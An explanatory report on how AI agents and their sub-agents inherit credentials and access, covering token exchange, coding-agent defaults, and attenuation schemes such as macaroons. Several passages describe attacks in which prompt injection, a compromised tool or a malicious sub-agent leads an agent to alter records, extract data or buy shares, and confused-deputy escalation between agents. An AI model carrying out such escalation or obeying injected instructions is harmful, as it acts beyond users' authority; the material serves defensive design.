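# Orphaned credentials and inherited access when AI agents create sub-agents

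## Agents, credentials and the life of a machine account

An orphaned credential is a password, key or other proof of permission that still works after the person, program or task that needed it has gone. Organisations have had them for as long as they have had computer accounts. For example, an administrator may leave, and a password that only they remembered still opens the payroll database. AI agents make the problem harder to contain because an agent can start further agents, each of which needs access to files, databases and outside services. That access can outlast the job, the agent that handed it over, or the employee who approved it.

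### What an agent needs in order to act

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, define an agent by a loop in which it plans a step, acts through the tools available to it, observes the result and repeats. A large language model does the planning. Software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and returns the results, while further software, the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools and services. Credentials normally sit in this surrounding software. The model outputs a proposed action as text, such as a query for last quarter's sales, and the program around it sends the request with a credential attached. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, point out that one such request may involve four separate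 parties: the user who wanted the task done, the model that chose the action, the running program that holds the credential, and the service that receives the call.

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent, its parent, starts to do part of the parent's task. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, says that a person typically designs and configures the system, but some systems can then create sub-agents on their own for specific sub-tasks. Whoever set up the first agent may therefore not know how many programs will need access. The number can also grow through copying, since one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents.

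A credential is anything a service accepts as proof that a caller may act. The simplest are passwords and API keys. An API is the interface through which one program calls another, and an API key is a long string of characters that the calling program sends with its request. Anyone who has the string can use it. A token is a credential for a stated set of permissions, called its scope, and often has a time limit. Most tokens that agents carry follow the OAuth standard. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes OAuth as a set of specifications for generating, protecting and delivering tokens. A service account is an account for software rather than for a person. A principal is any person, organisation or program that a system can identify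 and grant permissions to, so a manager, a service account and an agent can all be principals.

Before a service grants access to a resource, it should authenticate the caller, which establishes who is calling, and check authorisation, which determines what that caller may do. If an agent with a valid token requests a table of salaries but nobody has given it permission to read them, the service can authenticate the agent correctly and should still refuse the request. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, describes authorisation as the question of whether this agent may perform this action, on behalf of this party, at this time. Authentication and authorisation are easy to confuse because the same sign-in often starts both. OpenID Connect, a widely used sign-in standard, confirms which user has logged in, and Surapani and colleagues warn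 developers against treating that confirmation as permission for whatever an agent then does in the user's name.

A credential also cannot always express what a person means to permit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses "grant" for the part of a user's authority that the user delegates to an agent under stated conditions, and "approval" for an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. A manager's grant might be "read the sales figures until the report is done", but an ordinary OAuth scope cannot express that end condition. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope such as files.read does not encode the purpose of the task, the relevant set of documents or an expiry on completion. The service receives only a permission and perhaps an expiry time. If the report takes ten minutes and the token lasts a day, the token remains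 valid for almost a full day after the task ends, even though nothing has gone wrong.

### From request to removal

A well-run account goes through recognisable stages, whether it belongs to a person or a program. The table lists each stage and the record it should leave.

| Stage | What happens | Record it should leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | A person or program asks for access | Who asked, for which task, and for what access |
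| Approval | The owner of the data or system agrees | Who agreed, to what, and until when |
| Provisioning | An administrator or automated system creates the account and its access | Identifier, accountable owner, purpose, environment, permitted tools, right to create sub-agents |
| Use | The agent calls services | Agent, person it acts for, resource, action, decision and reason, and a number linking related events |
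| Renewal | A new credential replaces the old one | Reason, who authorised it, and withdrawal of the old credential |
| Review | Someone checks whether the access is still necessary | Reviewer, date, and decision to keep, narrow or remove |
| Deprovisioning | An administrator or automated system removes the account and its access | Time, credentials and onward delegations withdrawn, final state of the account |

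The provisioning entries follow Surapani and colleagues, who also propose that the register record the agent's model, its memory stores and the thresholds at which a human must approve an action. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) has the fullest list for use and renewal. The Coalition is an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, IBM and Amazon. Its catalogue of log events covers the creation, updating and decommissioning of agents, the issue and rotation of credentials, and consent requests and their outcomes. Oddly, it has no event for a periodic review, so someone reading the log could not tell a review that changed nothing from one that never took place.

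Credential renewal deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because it can leave the old credential active. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends issuing the new credential, deploying it, and revoking the old one after a short grace period. If revocation fails, everything still appears to work, because the agent has its new key and nobody is checking the old one. Reviews can also miss what Surapani and colleagues call tool-set drift. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain a tool for email or payments, which expands its access even though no one has changed its code. Surapani and colleagues would require fresh approval, or a new scope, whenever an agent gains a tool or starts delegating to sub-agents.

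Companies manage much of employees' access through personnel records. South describes how they use SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems, to adjust access as people join, change roles or leave. This works because employers need to record resignations promptly to stop paying salaries. Software doesn't resign or draw a salary, so companies lack the same prompt to close its accounts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the resulting service accounts as having long-lived credentials, which developers create and embed in configuration files, and standing permissions that nobody ever reviews. It also cites surveys by CyberArk, a security vendor, that put machine identities at several dozen for every human one in a typical enterprise. A vendor has an interest in a high figure, but even a much lower ratio would leave too many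 accounts for occasional manual checks.

An agent's access has more possible end points than an employee's. Surapani and colleagues list events that should trigger revocation, including task completion, cancellation of a workflow, removal of a tool, a change of prompt or model, a leaked credential and abnormal patterns of calls. None of these events reaches a personnel system, and somebody has to notice and interpret several of them. Even when a developer resigns and the company closes the developer's own account, a service account that the developer set up two years earlier can stay active under an owner who no longer works there. South advises automating removal and the transfer of ownership through standards such as SCIM, and not tying the management of an agent to a single user's workflow. An experimental draft would extend SCIM with a record type for agents that includes their owners.

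Revocation withdraws a credential or a delegation, whereas deprovisioning removes the account and everything it was entitled to. South argues that after an administrator revokes an agent's credentials, the agent may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, and so remain a dormant threat. The whitepaper therefore calls for a deletion signal that spreads to every connected system and clears the agent from their access lists, so that no orphaned privileges remain. Surapani and colleagues are wary of deletion because it can destroy the evidence of what an agent did, so they propose four states for an agent account (registered, active, suspended and retired). Systems can meet both concerns by removing the permissions and keeping the history. The Coalition's procedure does roughly this by revoking the certificates and tokens, deleting the secrets, marking the identity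 as retired and retaining the logs. If the retired agent created sub-agents, the history may also be the only list of them.

### Four ways of giving an agent access

An organisation has four main ways to give an agent read access to a database. They differ in whose name appears in the log and in what ends the access.

| Way in | Who appears in the log | What ends the access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's own login | The user | Closing the user's account or changing the password |
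| A shared key | The key, or the organisation that owns it | Someone replacing the key |
| A service account | The service account | Someone closing the account or replacing its credential |
| An identity of its own with short-lived tokens | The agent, and the user it acts for | Expiry, unless something renews the token |

The quickest way to give an agent access is to hand over the user's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of August 2026 by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials, and that many run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. The agent then has all of the user's access. South notes that services often log an agent's calls in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own actions, so an investigator who finds a deleted folder cannot tell which of the two deleted it. Critics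 tend to overlook that a shared login can make access easier to remove. Because the access is attached to an employee, the ordinary leaving procedure should remove it when the employee leaves, but the agent keeps its access if the task ends and the employee stays.

Shared keys make accountability even worse. A static API key does not prove who is calling, and NIST adds that such keys tend to give broad access and are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal keys that are long-lived or shared between agents and use them to impersonate an agent. The receiving service may record only a generic key, which Surapani and colleagues say makes attribution impossible. Replacing the key also cuts off every other program that depends on it, which gives administrators a reason to delay.

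A service account at least separates software from people. It can have narrower permissions than any employee, and investigators can see from its name in the log that a program acted. This works well enough for conventional software, which is stable and uses resources that someone has chosen beforehand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that service accounts suit agents less well because an agent chooses its actions while running, from inputs its developer never saw, and can delegate to other agents. If five agents use one account, the log has one name for all five and usually none for the person who set them to work. In an example from the Coalition for Secure AI, hidden instructions in an invoice agent's input, an attack known as prompt injection, cause it to alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments, all under a shared technical account.

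The remaining option is to give the agent its own identity. One common design uses SPIFFE, a framework in which a running program proves what it is to an identity authority and receives a cryptographic identity document, valid in some set-ups for only minutes. That document authenticates the agent but does not authorise it to do anything, so a separate token carries the delegation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that this token name the human principal, the task, the permitted tools and destinations, a budget and an expiry time. The Coalition's token format has one field for the user, as subject, and another for the agent, as actor, so both identities can be logged. Surapani and colleagues recommend the same split between identity and authority to solve the problem of how an agent can obtain its first credential before it has one. The agent's starting identity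 proves only which program is running, and the agent receives authority to act after the user, the policy and the particular request have been checked.

Nearly all the guidance favours this arrangement, and it is clearly the best of the four for tracing and removal, since access lapses unless something extends it. But long-running tasks outlive their first tokens and need renewals, and a five-minute token that software renews automatically lasts as long as the renewals continue. SPIFFE also depends on control over the machines where the agent runs, as South points out, so it does not readily extend to another company's systems. A log can also correctly name the agent behind an action that should not have happened. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then uses the agent's excessive privileges to change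 contracts and approve payments. The audit records look legitimate because a trusted agent did carry out the actions.

Practice has not settled, and even the Coalition for Secure AI leaves some room for shared identities. It wants each running instance to have its own identity and tells companies to eliminate shared accounts, yet it also describes a "crew" pattern in which collaborating agents use one service-account identity with a group label. The log may then show which crew acted but not which agent. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still inviting comments on which details an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. Galluzzo reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) that their paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The NIST centre responsible,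 the NCCoE, now summarises those comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the page's term for AI), and continues to invite more.

### A quarterly report and five agents

In a hypothetical example, a manager asks an agent to prepare the company's quarterly report. This report agent starts a data agent to collect the figures and a writing agent to draft the text. The data agent then starts a sales agent to query the sales tables and a costs agent to fetch expenses from an outside accounting service. Zhou and Zhang use a similar workflow, in which an assistant retrieves approved records, drafts a report, delegates the review and sends the result to a named recipient.

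In a well-organized deployment, every agent would hold credentials like those of the invoice agent described in the Coalition's guidance. That agent has separate short-lived credentials for reading invoices, reading purchase orders and making payments within strict limits, plus a token naming the user for work on the user's behalf. The company in this example has built up its systems over several years, and its agents hold a mixture of credentials.

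| Agent | Parent | Credentials | Where access could outlive its purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report agent | None; the manager starts it | A one-hour token naming manager and agent, for reading the finance folder and emailing the report; a refresh token, which obtains new tokens without asking the manager again | The refresh token can keep producing new tokens after the report has gone out |
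| Data agent | Report agent | A service account with standing permission to read the company's main database; a copy of the accounting key | The account stays open, and the key keeps working, until someone acts |
| Writing agent | Report agent | A one-hour token for writing to one folder | For the rest of the hour, if the draft is ready early |
| Sales agent | Data agent | A fifteen-minute token for reading the sales tables, which the data agent obtained through token exchange (trading one token for another) | For a few minutes |
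| Costs agent | Data agent | An API key that an administrator created at the accounting service for this report | Until someone replaces or deletes the key; copies may also remain in logs or working files |

The writing agent's and sales agent's tokens expire on their own. What happens to the refresh token depends on the company's settings, but closing the manager's account should disable it. The service account and the accounting key will keep working after the manager resigns, the quarter ends and all five agents are deleted, unless somebody disables them separately. They also leave the poorest records. The accounting service, for example, receives the same key whether the data agent or the costs agent is calling.

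Suppose the report goes out on Friday and every agent stops. The accounting key is now an orphaned credential, because it still works although its task is over. The service account may not be orphaned. If the company plans to use it for the next report in three months, it still has a purpose and is only idle. A reviewer who looks only at the date of last use cannot tell an idle account from an abandoned one. The reviewer could tell from the account's purpose and owner, which somebody should have recorded at provisioning.

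Suppose the manager cancels the work on Tuesday, and the software stops the report agent and the data agent but misses the two agents below them. The sales agent and the costs agent are now orphaned sub-agents, which keep running after their parent has stopped. The sales agent's token expires within fifteen minutes. The agent can then no longer query the database, but it can keep working with the figures it has already copied. Zhou and Zhang list both problems as known difficulties, since delegated agents can continue after the parent changes its plan and stored results can outlast access to their source. The costs agent is a bigger problem because its parent has stopped but its key still works. Stopping the agent would leave a working key for another person or program to find, while deleting only the key would leave the agent running with its copies of the expenses and any other access it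 has gained.

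## What a sub-agent inherits from its parent

In the quarterly-report example, the data agent and the costs agent can both use a key to the accounting service, though the company may never have decided that both should. Software that runs agents commonly gives a new sub-agent all of its parent's access unless a developer configures it to give less. Delegated tokens are a more deliberate way to pass on authority. But an agent can also get around its own limits without receiving any credential, by asking an agent with more privileges to act for it.

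### What passes at the start

A parent agent can start a sub-agent in seconds without involving an administrator. The parent's model outputs a request describing the task, and the harness opens a new conversation with a model and gives it instructions, the task, and a list of tools. The harness often carries out the sub-agent's actions with the credentials it already uses for the parent. In that case, nobody issues the sub-agent a credential, so nobody creates a provisioning record for it.

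Access can reach the sub-agent by five routes.

| Route | How it works | Example in the quarterly report | After the sub-agent stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment variables (named values that the operating system keeps for each running program) | The operating system copies them into each program the parent starts | The accounting key, if a developer stored it in a variable | The copy disappears, but the key still works |
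| Files | The sub-agent works in the same folders under the same user account | A configuration file containing the service account's password | The file stays |
| Open sessions | The sub-agent's requests go through an existing login | A browser already logged in to the accounting service | The login lasts until it times out or someone logs out |
| Tool connections | The sub-agent calls a tool over a connection the parent opened | The link to the company's database | The connection stays open for the parent |
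| Text of the task | The parent's model writes a key into the instructions | The accounting key, pasted into the costs agent's task | The key may remain in a saved transcript |

Keys in the text of a task are probably the hardest to clean up, because a model can repeat them in a summary, a file or a message to another agent. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that avoid this by leaving the key with an intermediary. In one, SUDP, a custodian program holds the credential and performs each operation after checking that the user approved it.

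Operating systems have had a similar default for decades. When one program starts another on Linux or Windows, the new program, called a child process, normally runs under the same user account and receives a copy of its parent's environment variables. On Linux, it can also keep using the parent's open files and network connections, unless the parent marked them to close. This is convenient because a text editor started from a terminal needs to open the user's files. A programmer can start the child with an empty environment or under an account with fewer permissions, but that takes extra work.

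This arrangement applies to coding agents because the shell commands they run are child processes. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) lists what researchers try to protect: the filesystem, the process and network environment, and any credentials the agent can reach.

The comparison with child processes has limits. A child process receives a snapshot of the variables, so later changes in the parent do not reach it, but sub-agents that share a harness can also share permissions that a user grants later. An operating system can also separate two processes if they run under different accounts, whereas only the harness separates two sub-agents that run inside one program under one account.

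### Defaults in two coding agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex, pass the parent's access to sub-agents unless someone changes the settings. The table draws on Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, as of November 2026, and OpenAI's *Subagents*, as of May 2026. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A sandbox limits what a program can access on the computer.

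| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools and connections by default | Most of the session's built-in tools, and its MCP connections | The parent session's MCP connections and skill settings |
| Limits on actions by default | The parent's permission mode, which determines what needs a person's approval | The parent's sandbox policy |
| If the user has switched off approval prompts | The sub-agent runs in the same mode, whatever its own settings | Codex applies the same choice to the sub-agent, whatever defaults its own file sets |
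| What a developer can set for each sub-agent | Permitted and forbidden tools, connections, checks before each tool call and, in some sessions, the permission mode | Sandbox mode, such as read-only, and connections |

Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Visual Studio Code and Cursor also have sub-agents, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about these tools.

An ordinary sub-agent in Claude Code can do nearly as much as its parent but starts with much less information. It receives its own instructions, a task message from the parent's model, the project's standing instructions and a summary of the state of the code, but not the earlier conversation or the files the parent has read. Its tools come from the session. A "fork" starts with the parent's whole conversation and exactly the same tools, so a password that a user pasted into the chat earlier is in every fork's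 context. Claude Code also keeps sub-agents' transcripts, including the results of tool calls, for 30 days by default.

In Claude Code, a developer can attach a connection to one sub-agent only. Claude Code opens the connection when that sub-agent starts and closes it when the sub-agent finishes. This comes close to ending access when the task ends, although the credential behind the connection may remain valid. If the developer instead refers to a connection by name, the sub-agent shares the parent's connection.

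Small mistakes can undo a restriction. Claude Code ignores setting names it does not recognise and reports no error, so if a developer misspells the field for forbidden tools, the sub-agent still has those tools. Turning on a sub-agent's long-term memory automatically enables tools for writing and editing files. Removing a tool may also leave the underlying ability in place, since a sub-agent without file-writing tools may still be able to write files through shell commands. Anthropic describes an example research agent with tools for reading, searching and running shell commands as unable to write files, but that limit depends on the permission rules and any sandbox around the shell.

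For finer control, Claude Code can run a developer's script before each tool call. Anthropic's example gives a database agent shell access but blocks any command that contains a word such as INSERT or DELETE. Anthropic prints the script twice, and the shorter version omits REPLACE and MERGE, which can also change data. Rashidi reports that a testing system called ShellSieve tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A read-only database login would be a firmer limit, because the database would reject the write.

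An instruction is an even weaker limit, because an agent can disregard it. In one of OpenAI's examples, three agents fix a fault in a web page. The agent that reproduces the fault in a browser is told not to edit application code, but its sandbox setting lets it write to the workspace. The agent that maps the code has a read-only sandbox, so it could not edit files even if it disregarded its instructions. The third agent, which makes the repair, has no sandbox setting of its own and inherits its parent's.

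A parent can also gain access through its sub-agent. When a background sub-agent in Claude Code asks for permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant also applies to the main conversation, so the parent gets a permission that only the sub-agent needed. Codex avoids one version of this problem when nobody is present to approve requests, because any action that needs new approval fails and the parent receives the error.

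### Passing authority through a token

A sub-agent that copies its parent's key usually acts under the parent's name as well. Token exchange can keep the two agents' identities separate. A program presents one token to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, and receives another for a particular purpose. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), which engineers usually call RFC 8693, formalised this procedure after Microsoft, Salesforce and others were already using it in production.

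In the quarterly-report example, the sales agent needs a fifteen-minute token for the sales tables. The report agent already has a token that names the manager as subject and itself as actor, and it sends this token to the data agent with the task.

1. The data agent sends the authorisation server the report agent's token as the "subject token", which identifies the person it is acting for. It adds its own identity token as the "actor token", which identifies the program that will act.
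2. The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy. The subject token may contain a field called `may_act`, naming a party that may act for the manager, which the server can check.
3. The server issues a short-lived token with the manager as subject, the data agent as current actor and the report agent as an earlier actor.
4. The data agent makes a second exchange. It presents this new token as the subject token and the sales agent's identity token as the actor token, and asks for permission to read the sales database.
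5. The server issues the final token, and the data agent passes it to the sales agent.

Leaving out the issuer and the times, the final token would contain this:

```
{
  "sub": "manager",
  "aud": "sales-database",
  "scope": "sales.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sales-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "data-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "report-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The first three lines name the subject, the service that should accept the token and the permitted action. The outermost `act` field names the current actor, the sales agent. Earlier actors are nested inside it, with the oldest deepest. An investigator can trace the path from the manager to the sales agent from a single token.

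Jones and colleagues, however, require a service to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a query. They describe earlier actors in the path as "informational only". Here the database may check the manager, the sales agent, the scope and the expiry time. If the company suspends the data agent five minutes after the exchange, the database should still accept the sales agent's token for the remaining ten minutes unless someone revokes that token, because the data agent appears only in the history.

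Under this rule, the database does not need to recognise every agent further up the chain, and the sales agent cannot gain rights merely because a powerful agent appears in its history. But the history contains too little information to support a careful decision. The `act` fields identify the earlier actors but do not record what each was allowed to do or when its authority expired. The standard also does not require each agent to sign its own step, so a reader has to trust the authorisation server's account of the chain.

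Some of these protections are optional. If the data agent sends no actor token, the new token names only the manager, and the database cannot detect that an agent is calling. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. The server may also accept exchanges from programs that have not authenticated themselves, which lets anyone who steals a token exchange it for others.

Token exchange does not guarantee that access narrows, either. The report agent's token covered the finance folder and email, but not the sales tables. The server can still issue a token for those tables if its policy allows the manager to read them. An agent can also request too much access by mistake, because listing several scopes and several services in one request amounts to requesting every scope at every service. If the data agent asked in one request for read access to the sales database and write access to a temporary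 store, it would also be asking for write access to the sales database.

After the exchange, renewing the old token does not extend the new one, and revoking the old token does not necessarily cancel the new one. Some implementations pass revocations on, but the standard does not require this. Jones and colleagues also allow the server to issue a refresh token when a program needs access after the original credential has stopped working. They say servers will not typically do this when exchanging one temporary credential for another, but if one does, a sub-agent could keep obtaining new tokens after the manager's login has ended.

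### Proposals for a fuller record

Several proposals would put more information about the delegation into the tokens. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) suggests one token to identify the user, another to identify the agent, and a third to connect the two and state what the agent may do. A service can then inspect the agent's authority to act for the user as a separate object. South's whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation focuses more on describing the problems than on specifying a format. Kolhe (2026), in *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, quotes its statement that the "true power" of an agent ecosystem comes from agents delegating sub-tasks to other agents. The same passages list difficulties this creates, including narrowing permissions along a chain, keeping someone accountable, and getting different identity systems to work together.

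Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, goes further by proposing that services check the delegation chain. Each step records who issued the delegation, who gave and received authority, when, and with what scope. It can also include a purpose, constraints and an identifier for use in revocation. A service must check that it trusts every issuer, that whoever receives authority in one step is the one who gives it in the next, and that nobody passed on a permission they did not have. Under RFC 8693, by contrast, the chain must not affect the access decision.

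The sales agent would fail the last of those checks, because the report agent never had permission to read the sales tables. The company could fix this by giving the report agent that permission, even though the report agent would need it only to pass it on. The same would apply to any other permission that agents further down need. A strict rule against widening access can therefore encourage companies to give the top agent too much access.

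OIDC-A requires a token to name the most recent delegator, but the full chain of delegation and separate signatures for each step are optional. It puts this information in an ID token, the login token of OpenID Connect, which services do not normally accept as permission to act. OIDC-A is one author's proposal, though its title makes it sound like a finished standard.

Work at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, is also at an early stage. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain across repeated exchanges. It defines six alternatives, including versions that disclose the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a related gap,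 the lack of a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. Both documents are drafts, not standards, and the June version of the first expires on 17 December 2026.

Zhou and Zhang note that the protocols agents already use, including MCP's authorisation rules and the Agent-to-Agent protocol, standardise how the two ends authenticate but only coarse scopes. Kolhe adds that the frameworks developers use to link models and tools typically leave developers to narrow scopes themselves. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software and would benefit from demand for a remedy, but product documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI is consistent with this. Token exchange is established, but a delegation chain that independent services can verify is still mostly a proposal.

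### The confused deputy

An agent can sometimes get around its limits without receiving a token or key. Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in 1988, using the case of a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file in that directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy". It had authority from both the system and the user, and it used the system's authority to carry out the user's request.

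Reid and colleagues apply the idea to agents. An agent that lacks permission for an action asks one that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. They consider language models especially susceptible because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction.

In the quarterly-report example, the writing agent can write to one folder but has no access to the accounting service. While drafting a paragraph on travel costs, it asks the data agent for every employee's individual expense claims, and the data agent fetches them with its accounting key. The accounting service responds correctly, since the key is valid, but its log contains no trace of the writing agent. Revoking the writing agent's token afterwards would not remove the claims from its draft.

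Reid and colleagues also describe a variant in which the first agent configures and launches an agent with more privileges to perform the forbidden action. This requires a system where a child can have access that its parent lacks. Claude Code allows this by design, since a developer can give a sub-agent a connection that the main conversation does not have. This is often good practice because it keeps a sensitive tool away from an agent that reads a lot of untrusted material, but it protects little if that agent can send the sub-agent any request. An agent that writes its own helper does face one obstacle in Claude Code, which loads new connections defined in a project's files only after the user has marked the folder as trusted.

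Security researchers have demonstrated similar attacks. According to Kolhe, the security company AppOmni disclosed in October 2025 that low-privileged agents in ServiceNow's Now Assist, a business software product, could enlist higher-privileged ones and extract data. The research group Unit 42 showed that a sub-agent could also manipulate its parent. In its demonstration, a financial assistant asked a malicious research agent for market news. The research agent hid instructions in its answer, and the assistant bought ten shares while the user saw only a news summary. The research agent did not need permission to trade, because its parent had it. This was a proof of concept in which an attacker controlled one of the agents, so it does not indicate how often this happens in ordinary use.

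Claude Code partly protects against this by labeling a sub-agent's report as carrying no authority from the user, flagging some text that imitates system messages, and never treating a message from another agent as the user's approval. Anthropic warns that scanning reports does not replace restricting what a sub-agent can access. That seems right, since a label works only if the receiving model follows it.

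Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at each delegation and checking authorisation again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff or a delay. Zhou and Zhang describe SAGA, a system that partly follows this advice by separating permission to contact an agent from authorisation of the requests that follow. The data agent would then have to check whether the manager had approved the writing agent's request for expense claims, even though the data and writing agents routinely exchange messages.

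Token exchange can help with that check, but only at certain points. If the data agent exchanged the writing agent's token for a new one, the new token would at least show the accounting service that the request was for the manager. It would still list the writing agent only as an earlier actor, and RFC 8693 does not let the service refuse a request on that basis. The data agent or the authorisation server would have to refuse the request before it reached the accounting service.

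## Narrowing access at each delegation

A company could prevent much of the unwanted inheritance in the quarterly-report example by letting each agent pass on some or all of its own scope, but nothing else. Engineers call this attenuation, and many recent designs for agent delegation include it. Under this rule, an agent's descendants can never have more access than it does, but someone still has to decide how much access each child should get.

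### The subset rule and its proof

S₀ is the scope of the original grant, S₁ is the scope of the first agent, S₂ is the scope of that agent's child, and so on. The rule requires Sₙ₊₁ ⊆ Sₙ at every delegation, meaning that every permission in the child's scope is also in the parent's. By induction, no agent in the chain can have a permission outside S₀.

The first agent's scope lies within S₀ because the rule applies to the first delegation. If the scope of the agent at step n lies within S₀, its child's scope does too, because the child can have only permissions that this agent has. By induction, this holds for a chain of any length, and it holds for each branch when a parent starts several sub-agents.

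For example, the manager might let the report agent read sales data, read expense data and email the report. The report agent passes the two reading permissions to the data agent, which passes only the permission to read sales data to the sales agent. The sales agent cannot use its delegated access to send email, whatever instructions it receives.

The proof is short because it assumes a great deal:

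- A trusted component checks every delegation, and every service refuses requests outside the caller's scope. An agent that simply hands over a copied password avoids the first check.
- Somebody has defined what it means for one scope to be narrower than another.
- The parent's scope does not shrink later. If the company removes the data agent's access to expenses, a child that received it earlier may now have more access than its parent.
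- Permissions keep their meaning. If an administrator adds payroll to a group of tables called "finance", everyone with access to "finance" gains payroll. The subset rule still holds, because the root gains it too, but the upper limit has risen.
- No agent has access from another source.

Comparing scopes can be difficult because some comparisons require domain-specific rules. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a user who lets a coordinating agent plan a trip from Los Angeles to Paris for two on a $5,000 budget. The coordinator lets a flight agent hold seats on a $1,500 budget. Software can easily check that 1,500 is less than 5,000, but deciding whether a two-day stopover in Reykjavik counts as part of a trip to Paris depends on rules that someone in the travel business has to write. The paper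 mentions only in a footnote that this comparison is domain-specific, although no service could check the chain without it.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proves a stronger version that includes a damage budget. Each resource r has a rating, blast(r), between 0 and 1, for its contribution to the possible damage. An agent can reach r only if r is in its scope and

```
blast(r) ≤ agent's ceiling − amount already used
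```

A child agent's scope and usage ceiling cannot exceed its parent's. The parent's prior use also counts against the child's ceiling, so the child starts with no more budget left than its parent. If the parent keeps using its budget after starting the child, the system has to add that use to the child's count too, or the child could end up with more left than its parent.

Neither version of the rule forces access to narrow. Every set is a subset of itself, so a system in which each sub-agent inherits all of its parent's access still obeys the rule. Muruaga's design addresses this by having software outside the model, rather than the parent, decide each child's access. The child gets only the permissions that are in both its parent's scope and the scope defined for its role.

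### Tokens that a holder can narrow

The holder of an ordinary signed token cannot narrow it, because the issuer's signature covers the whole contents and any change, even removing a permission, invalidates it. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent delegation, notes that in OAuth only the authorisation server can narrow a scope, when it issues a token. This is why the data agent in the earlier example had to return to the server for each exchange. A parent could instead keep its token and make calls on the child's behalf. This sends more traffic through the parent, but has the advantage that the child loses access when the parent stops.

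*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token that any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. A function called HMAC computes the signature by combining a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work out the key from the code. To add a caveat, a holder uses the current signature as the key for computing the next one.

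Suppose the sales database has a secret key K and issues a macaroon to the report agent. The report agent restricts it to reading and passes it to the data agent, which restricts it to the sales table and passes it to the sales agent. The right-hand column shows who receives each signature:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "report-71")           report agent
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = read")    data agent
s2 = HMAC(s1, "table = sales")       sales agent
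```

The sales agent receives the identifier, both caveats and s2, but not s0 or s1. When it sends a query, the database starts from K, repeats the three steps and checks that the result is s2. It then checks the query against both caveats. If the sales agent deletes "table = sales", it needs s1 as the signature, which it cannot calculate from s2. It could add "table = payroll", but the database requires every caveat to be true, so the macaroon would not work for any table. The data agent still has s1 and can make a different macaroon for another child.

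The main drawback of macaroons is that only the issuing service can verify them. Verification requires K, and anyone with K could make a macaroon with no caveats. Biscuit tokens avoid this by using public-key signatures. They also carry rules in a small logic language, which a service can check locally (*Vouchsafe*, 2026). Birgisson and colleagues expected nearly every macaroon to have a time limit, and they describe caveats that restrict the arguments of a request. *AIP*'s further objection, that macaroon caveats are too simple for time limits, budgets or limits on a tool's parameters, is therefore mostly wrong. Budgets are harder, because somebody has to count what the agents spend, and a list of caveats cannot do that.

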